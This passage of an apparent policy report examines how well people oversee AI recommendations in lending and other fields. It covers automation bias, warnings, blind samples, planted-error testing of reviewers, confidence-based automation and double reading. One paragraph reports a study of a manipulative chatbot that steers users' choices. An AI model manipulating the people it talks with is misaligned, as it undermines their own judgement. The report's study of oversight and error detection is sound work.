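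Hospitals and emergency services may instead want to remove the AI's recommendation. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly varied the race and religion of the man in crisis. A biased AI influenced decisions when it recommended what to do, but not when it only flagged a risk of violence. Dreyfuss and Hoong improved decisions by making a good score more like an instruction, whereas here people decided better when a biased AI gave no instruction. A bank can't tell which approach to use unless it knows how good its model is.

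### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

Warnings are easy to give, and European law already expects reviewers to be aware of automation bias. Vicente and Matute (2026) report experiments from the University of Deusto in Spain in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from the mix of dark and light cells in a picture. The AI was wrong in 10 of 60 cases, always for the same mix of cells. The table shows how often participants erred in those 10 cases.

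| Participants | Warned | Not warned | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 175 students | 13% | 29% | Not tested |
| 198 online participants | 17% | 30% | Not tested |
| 243 online participants | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The warned students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. A third group of students, who read that 80% were correct, made mistakes in 20% of these cases, a rate between those of the other two groups but not significantly different from either. The online participants read only a general statement that AI can be biased and make errors.

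The third experiment repeated the second and added a group without AI. This time the warning made no significant difference while people had the AI's help, and both groups with AI made at least eight times as many mistakes as people working alone. Most people in the AI groups said they had noticed the AI's errors, and they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. They still accepted wrong answers that they could probably have spotted by themselves.

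Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning still protected people after the AI was switched off. In that final phase, warned participants made mistakes in 15% of the cases that the AI used to get wrong, compared with 24% for unwarned participants and 6% for those who never had AI. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly. Vicente and Matute base their conclusion on the finding that only the unwarned group did significantly worse than the people who never had AI, which is weaker evidence than a significant difference between the warned and unwarned groups.

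A warning might work better when a problem appears than at the start of a task. *AI Watchdog* tested 150 people as they made choices while talking to a manipulative chatbot. Warnings beside suspicious messages cut the share of choices that followed the chatbot's steering from 72% to 54%. Requiring people to reply to the warning in writing gave no detectable extra benefit. Each group had only 30 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A lender would also have trouble copying the method, because software that could identify wrong credit scores could correct them.

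### Learning from the system's mistakes

People might check more carefully if they had seen the system fail. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI make early mistakes followed it less. But seeing mistakes can also lead people to reject good advice, as it did in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues.

Beck and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. The AI's first three figures were all wrong for half of their online workers and all right for the other half. This made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the next seven. But the workers had to spot the early errors for themselves, so this is weak evidence about training in which an instructor points out and explains each mistake.

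The kind of error mattered much more. Participants caught 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that broke one of the rules for what counted as an emission, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen. Telling people to be more careful would probably do little about those errors, because catching them required understanding the rules.

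A bank could use its own records in the same way. If its model underrates people with seasonal income, officers could practise on past files from couriers and roofers, some with a wrong score and some with a right one, and learn which bank statements help tell the two apart. They need both kinds because officers who see only wrong scores may start dismissing every low score for a courier. Dreyfuss and Hoong, reviewing earlier research on training against biased judgment, found that it rarely works unless it is very extensive. They also found that any benefits tend to stay within the subject taught, though this may not matter much for a loan officer.

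### Professionals and online volunteers

Most of the evidence on forced pauses and warnings comes from online participants and students doing unfamiliar tasks. They may have less reason than a loan officer to trust their own judgment, and nothing happens to them if they are wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online workers gained less from AI than other participants did, and the tutors resisted wrong answers better than online participants did. Given these differences, the effects may not be the same size in a bank, though the findings don't show that professionals are immune.

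The loan specialists in the coarsening experiment had an average of 12 years' experience, but about a quarter of them came from an online panel. They saw a few facts about each applicant, couldn't ask for documents, and had no manager or sales target. An officer handling real applications is more likely to have information that the model lacks, so a different screen may work best.

Only two of these remedies have evidence from lenders' real decisions: having evaluators judge a case before they see the recommendation, which the Colombian bank tried, and showing them the factors behind it. Only showing the factors clearly reduced mistakes. Explanations have performed poorly in many online experiments, but for a lender they currently have better support than forced pauses or warnings, provided that officers can check them against the file.

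## Blind samples, planted errors and other organisational designs

Besides improving the screen its officers use, a bank can change how many files they get, what happens when they override a score, and whether anyone tests them. Before changing any of these, it should measure how much its officers defer to the scores and how many wrong scores they catch.

### Withholding the score at random

A bank can measure a score's influence with blind samples, by withholding the score from randomly chosen files, as Dane County did with its judge. Suppose officers who see "decline" refuse 97% of applicants, while officers with similar files and no score refuse 80%. The score adds 17 refusals per 100 applicants. With 400 files in each group, the true effect is probably between 13 and 21 points, but with 50 it could be anywhere from about 5 to 29.

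A blind sample can also show whether deference makes or loses the bank money. Suppose that out of 1,000 van loan applicants with failing scores, officers approve 200 when they can't see the score and 30 when they can. Each loan earns $1,500 if the borrower repays and loses $8,500 otherwise. If 24 of the 200 default, the bank earns $60,000 from them. It would earn only $45,000 from the 30 even if they all repaid, so deference is costing it money. If 40 of the 200 default, the bank loses $100,000, and its officers were right to defer.

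The drawback is that whether an applicant gets a loan depends partly on a random draw. To avoid this, the bank could have a second officer judge the file without seeing the score, while the ordinary decision stands. The bank would then learn nothing new about repayment, and the second officer might take less care over a decision that doesn't count. But an agency that investigates child abuse may reasonably prefer a second review to hiding a useful warning from the person in charge.

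### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Planted errors show how many wrong scores officers catch, which a blind sample doesn't, and airports have the most experience with them. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company has supported the UK's regulated TIP scheme for more than 20 years. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the picture of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately reveals whether it was a test. If it was, the screener has to inspect the bag again without the fake item, in case it also contains a real one.

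Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed nearly 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who found more of the fake items also did better in the covert tests, so the planted images give useful information about how well screeners detect real items. But screeners found 79% of the real items and a larger share of the fake ones, so planted tests probably overstate their ability to detect real items.

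Judging one person takes many tests. Reliability is the share of the variation in screeners' results that reflects real differences between them rather than luck. If a set of tests has reliability r, a set k times as long has reliability

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

In the first six months, 93 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. Twice as many would have given about 0.82, just above the minimum of 0.8 that Buser and colleagues recommend before results have consequences for anyone. In the last six months, reaching even 0.7 took 189 tests, because most screeners were finding nearly all the fake items and their results hardly differed. They may have become more skilled or got to know the images.

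Baggage screeners can also spot a test when the fake item looks artificial. For *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (2025), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger had 83 professional screeners examine 600 X-ray images with and without the fake item. The item looked artificial in about one image in six, for example because it lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. The researchers estimated that without this clue the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%.

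These studies support using planted images for measurement. They don't show that the images make screeners better at finding real bombs, although airports also use them for that purpose.

Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) note in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that US clinical laboratories must process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples, or face sanctions. They want AI companies to test human reviewers of AI agents the same way, and say nobody has published such a test. Lenders don't seem to have published results from such tests either.

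### Planting a wrong credit score

Suppose the courier's bank plants 100 files with wrong scores and its officers catch 60. The true detection rate then lies roughly between 50% and 69%. That is precise enough to show that the bank has a problem, but the bank learns little about any one officer. If an officer catches six out of ten, the range is 31% to 83%. If planted files made up 2% of the total, an officer who decides 20 files a day would see about 100 of them in a year and spend about a week on them.

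The bank should plant only errors that the file reveals, such as a bankruptcy that a letter in the file shows to be someone else's. It also needs to plant files with correct scores. The airport tests count only hits, so a screener who reported every bag would get full marks. A loan officer who overrode every score would too, if the bank planted only errors.

The choice of planted errors also matters. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. Although the study tested AI reviewers rather than people, a bank would still be wise to plant some files with missing documents as well as some with false ones.

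The bank could also record which documents officers open. In *Counting the Bandages*, AI reviewers looked for one wrong figure in a company report. Those that looked up a single line caught a third of the errors, while those that looked up all nine lines caught all of them. The reviewers missed errors only because they hadn't looked up the figures. An officer who opened the letter about the bankruptcy and still accepted the score would need different help from one who never opened it.

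*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a proposal for overseeing AI that builds and tests software, argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. That conclusion is too strong, because the machine's errors may leave no trace that the operator could find. It is justified if the operator also accepts planted errors that are obvious from the case file.

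Planted cases have their own risks. An officer who telephones an invented applicant's employer will soon discover the test. Buser and colleagues warn that with instant feedback, screeners may assume a bag is safe once the system indicates that it wasn't a test. A bank could avoid this by giving officers their results at the end of the month.

The worst outcome would be for a planted case to affect a real person. If the bank altered a real applicant's score and the officer accepted it, the applicant could lose a loan. Invented applicants are safer, provided the software keeps their files out of credit bureaus and fraud databases. A planted gun alert at a school would need far stricter precautions, since armed police came to Kenwood High School even after reviewers had cancelled an alert there.

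### Letting the AI decide when it is confident

A bank could also give its officers only the cases where they do better than the model. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a method for choosing those cases and tests it on fact-checking.

They started with an AI that gave each statement a probability x of being true, and adjusted the probabilities so that, for example, 70% of statements rated 70% really were true. Next they showed people these ratings and recorded how often people classified the statements correctly at each one. They call this accuracy V(x). An AI that decides alone chooses the likelier answer, so it is right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is then

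$$\text{automate if } \max(x,\,1-x) > V(x), \text{ and otherwise ask a person}$$

The same curve shows how precise the AI's advice should be. Suppose half the cases have a rating of 40% and half have 60%. A vague message that doesn't distinguish between them is equivalent to a rating of 50%. Exact ratings work better if the curve bends upwards, so that the average of V(0.4) and V(0.6) is higher than V(0.5). The curve did bend upwards here, which favours exact ratings, whereas the loan specialists in the coarsening experiment had done best with a vague message.

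The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or which other cases they get. To test this, Agarwal and colleagues used results from 1,501 US adults to predict how a new group would perform under five arrangements. All the predictions came within 1.6 percentage points of the actual results. Participants judged statements based on Wikipedia, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. The AI, a 2024 model called GPT-4o, had no web access.

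| Who decided | Correct |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's rating | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's rating | 72.3% |
| People, with a rating simplified to three levels | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its rating | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its rating | 74.9% |

Dividing the cases between people and the AI worked slightly better than having people use the AI on every case or leaving every case to the AI. Showing people the AI's rating on the cases left to them added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance.

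People did worse than the AI whenever it put the chance that a statement was true below 33% or above 69%, because they contradicted it too often. Agarwal and colleagues found that the main cause was overconfidence. Of the statements that people called definitely false, 29% were true. Yet people also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure. For example, someone who vaguely remembers that a bridge opened in 1932 might see that the AI gives 1934 an 85% chance of being right, decide that a search is unnecessary, and still go with their memory.

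They estimate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting people's distrust of the AI would add only 0.1. The reduced effort did little harm. Professionals may differ, since the radiologists in the earlier experiment gave the AI too little weight.

Better models leave less for people to do. In a 2026 update, Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide the statements between people and GPT-5.6 Sol with web access, which was right 86.4% of the time on its own. People would decide 13.9% of the statements, down from 45.5% with the older model, but accuracy would rise only to 86.7%. If people decided every statement with the model's help, accuracy would fall to 83%. These figures assume that people would respond to the new model's ratings as they did to the old one's.

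A lender would have trouble using the method because it requires knowing the right answer even for refused applicants. Automation also leaves the model's confident mistakes uncorrected, because they would never reach an officer.

Reviewing some of the automated cases would help. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on US food benefits. When the AI detected fewer errors than the main scenario assumed, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by also reviewing some unflagged cases.

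*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which AI decisions an expert should check. The method keeps the share of errors that escape checking below a chosen limit, and it reduced the checking needed in tests on tasks such as screening harmful requests to AI models. But the guarantee doesn't cover errors that the expert checks and fails to catch. Suppose an AI makes 80 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 20 of them escape checking. If the expert catches 60% of the other 60, 24 of those are missed and 44 errors remain in total.

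People could also review the model's rules instead of its decisions. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) turns past decisions about donated kidneys into 113 readable rules, so that clinicians wouldn't have to audit 21,574 organs one by one. Clinicians could keep a rule, reverse it, or leave decisions about the organs it covers to people. Such a review might have found the wrong fee in Wells Fargo's mortgage tool, which wasn't visible in any borrower's file. But so far only an AI has audited the kidney rules, as a proof of concept.

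*AllotNet* (2026), a system for allocating humanitarian aid, has a simpler rule that the software may queue cases for a person but may not reject anyone on its own. A lender that adopted this rule would automate only approvals. The rule would protect applicants only if someone really considered the refusals, and a signature doesn't guarantee that, as Cigna's refusals show, since all of them were signed by a doctor.

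### Two people, separately

In independent double reading, two people judge the same case without seeing each other's answer, and a third settles any disagreement. Many European breast screening programmes read mammograms this way. Double reading roughly doubles the human work, unlike dividing the caseload, which reduces it.

If two readers each catch 60 of 100 wrong scores and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 16, so together they catch 84. In practice, their mistakes are probably related. If 30 of the wrong scores can't be detected from the file and each reader independently catches 60 of the other 70, together they catch about 69, so the second reader adds nine instead of 24. Two readers also challenge more correct scores than one. If each wrongly challenges 2% of 900 correct scores, the third person has about 36 of these challenges to settle instead of 18.

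Professionals can disagree widely about what counts as an error. In a pilot for *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026), ten clinicians each rated the same 50 decisions by a clinical AI. Their agreement, measured by kappa (0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement), was 0.28 on whether a decision contained an error and only 0.04 on whether it was unacceptable. One reviewer's verdict is therefore unreliable, but adding a second reviewer would create many disputes for a third to settle.

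Both readers lose some independence if they start from the same AI output. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a research paper that four reviewers originally scored 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people who instead worked from a single AI critique scored it 5, 5, 5 and 6. One reviewed paper proves very little, but a bank that saw similar agreement among its own reviewers might mistake it for confirmation.

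A second reviewer helps more if they make different mistakes from the first. Together, Litvak's AI systems caught 93 of the 100 planted errors, 22 more than the best one alone, though Litvak didn't count false alarms. Researchers don't seem to have tested double reading for credit or benefit scores. A lender could start by having a second officer review a random sample of refusals, which would limit the delay and show how often two officers disagree.

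### Time, protection and appeals

None of these designs helps officers who have too little time. If reading bank statements properly takes 15 minutes, an officer can check 32 files in eight hours, and one with a quota of 60 cannot avoid deferring. The EU lets airport screeners inspect X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a stretch, although, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, little is known about how performance changes over time. CASRA (2018), a Swiss security research centre, describes planted-image data in which detection began to fall after ten minutes under a heavy workload. A bank could use planted files in the same way to find the caseload at which its officers start missing more errors.

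Officers also need to know that a sensible override won't count against them. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends checking whether reviewers have the time, evidence, authority and organisational protection to judge independently. For the courier's loan, the bank would protect the officer by assessing the decision on what the bank statements showed at the time, even if the courier later defaulted. It would also avoid setting targets for agreeing with the software, like those reported at naviHealth. But protecting overrides gives officers more discretion, and Kentucky's judges used theirs more harshly against Black defendants, so the bank would have to compare overrides for similar applicants from different groups.

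*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests asking reviewers for a written reason whether they agree or disagree with a recommendation, and auditing a sample of the agreements. This would stop agreement from being the easier choice. Reviewers might paste the same sentence into every file, so the auditor should judge the application before reading the reviewer's reason.

Appeals reveal only some wrong refusals. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 appeal and 30 win. If 10% of the refusals that nobody appealed were also wrong, that makes another 95 mistakes. The true error rate is then 12.5%, compared with a 60% success rate on appeal and the 3% of refusals that the bank reversed. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns against judging an appeals process by the number of cases it receives, because people may not know about it or may fear the consequences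 of complaining. It also recommends checking that a different person re-examines each case. The bank could estimate how many unappealed refusals were wrong by giving a random sample of them the same review.

Most of these measures are still proposals. The Zhejiang lender did start counting defaults when it evaluated officers, and conflicts of interest did less damage afterwards. But nobody seems to have compared similar offices that do and don't protect overrides, require reasons for agreeing with the score, or audit decisions that agree with it.

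### Whether to rely on a reviewer at all

Ben Green, who ran the lending and pretrial experiments with Yiling Chen, thinks governments rely too much on human review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies and identifies two flaws. People mostly can't do the checking the policies expect. As a result, the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without making them safe. If a benefits tool wrongly cuts off a family, the agency can blame the caseworker who approved the decision, although the agency chose the tool and set the caseload. Requiring "meaningful" oversight doesn't make the caseworker any better able to find the error. A right of appeal doesn't solve the problem either, because it leaves the people harmed to get the error corrected.

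Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works before the public reviews and approves the plan. He says some safeguards still need evaluation, including written justifications for overrides and approval by a supervisor.

His claim about people's abilities is too sweeping for some workplaces. Allegheny's child-welfare workers, who had information from the call and the family's records, caught many scores that were too low. But nobody could have known this without studying those workers, which supports his demand for evidence. An agency could gather such evidence by planting errors before it relies on its reviewers.

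*READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding whether companies should deploy AI agents, measures how often human review succeeds, or states the assumed rate, and then assesses the person and the AI together. If an agency's tool makes 100 errors and reviewers catch between 50% and 69% of them, the agency should expect 31 to 50 to get through. It can then decide whether that is acceptable instead of assuming that review will catch them all.

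*Keeping an Eye on AI* proposes spreading human oversight over several layers. In its example of software that assesses job applicants, the person handling an application can ignore the AI's evaluation and judge the applicant independently. Other staff watch for problems across many applicants, and a compliance team can suggest ways to make the evaluation fairer. Both groups can switch it off. The proposal doesn't show that any of these layers works, but it answers part of Green's objection, because a caseworker no longer has to find faults that are visible only across thousands of cases.

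Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that lawmakers focus too narrowly on one person and one machine. In her view, people's ability to oversee AI depends on their relationships with colleagues, developers and the people their decisions affect. A confident risk score may discourage a professional from asking a colleague for advice, and over time that professional may become less willing to hear criticism. She also wants developers and users to work together more closely. An officer who keeps seeing couriers' income recover in March could then tell the model's developers.

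The Colorado trial gives her some support, since teams discussed each family and children seemed to fare better when the teams had a score. But the trial had no comparison group of people working alone, so it can't show that the discussion made the difference.

Talking to colleagues can also spread a mistake. If a senior officer says that the model is always right about couriers, a junior officer may stop looking at couriers' bank statements. A bank could have both officers record their decisions separately and discuss the file only if they disagree. That would keep their decisions independent, as double reading requires, and still give them a reason to talk.
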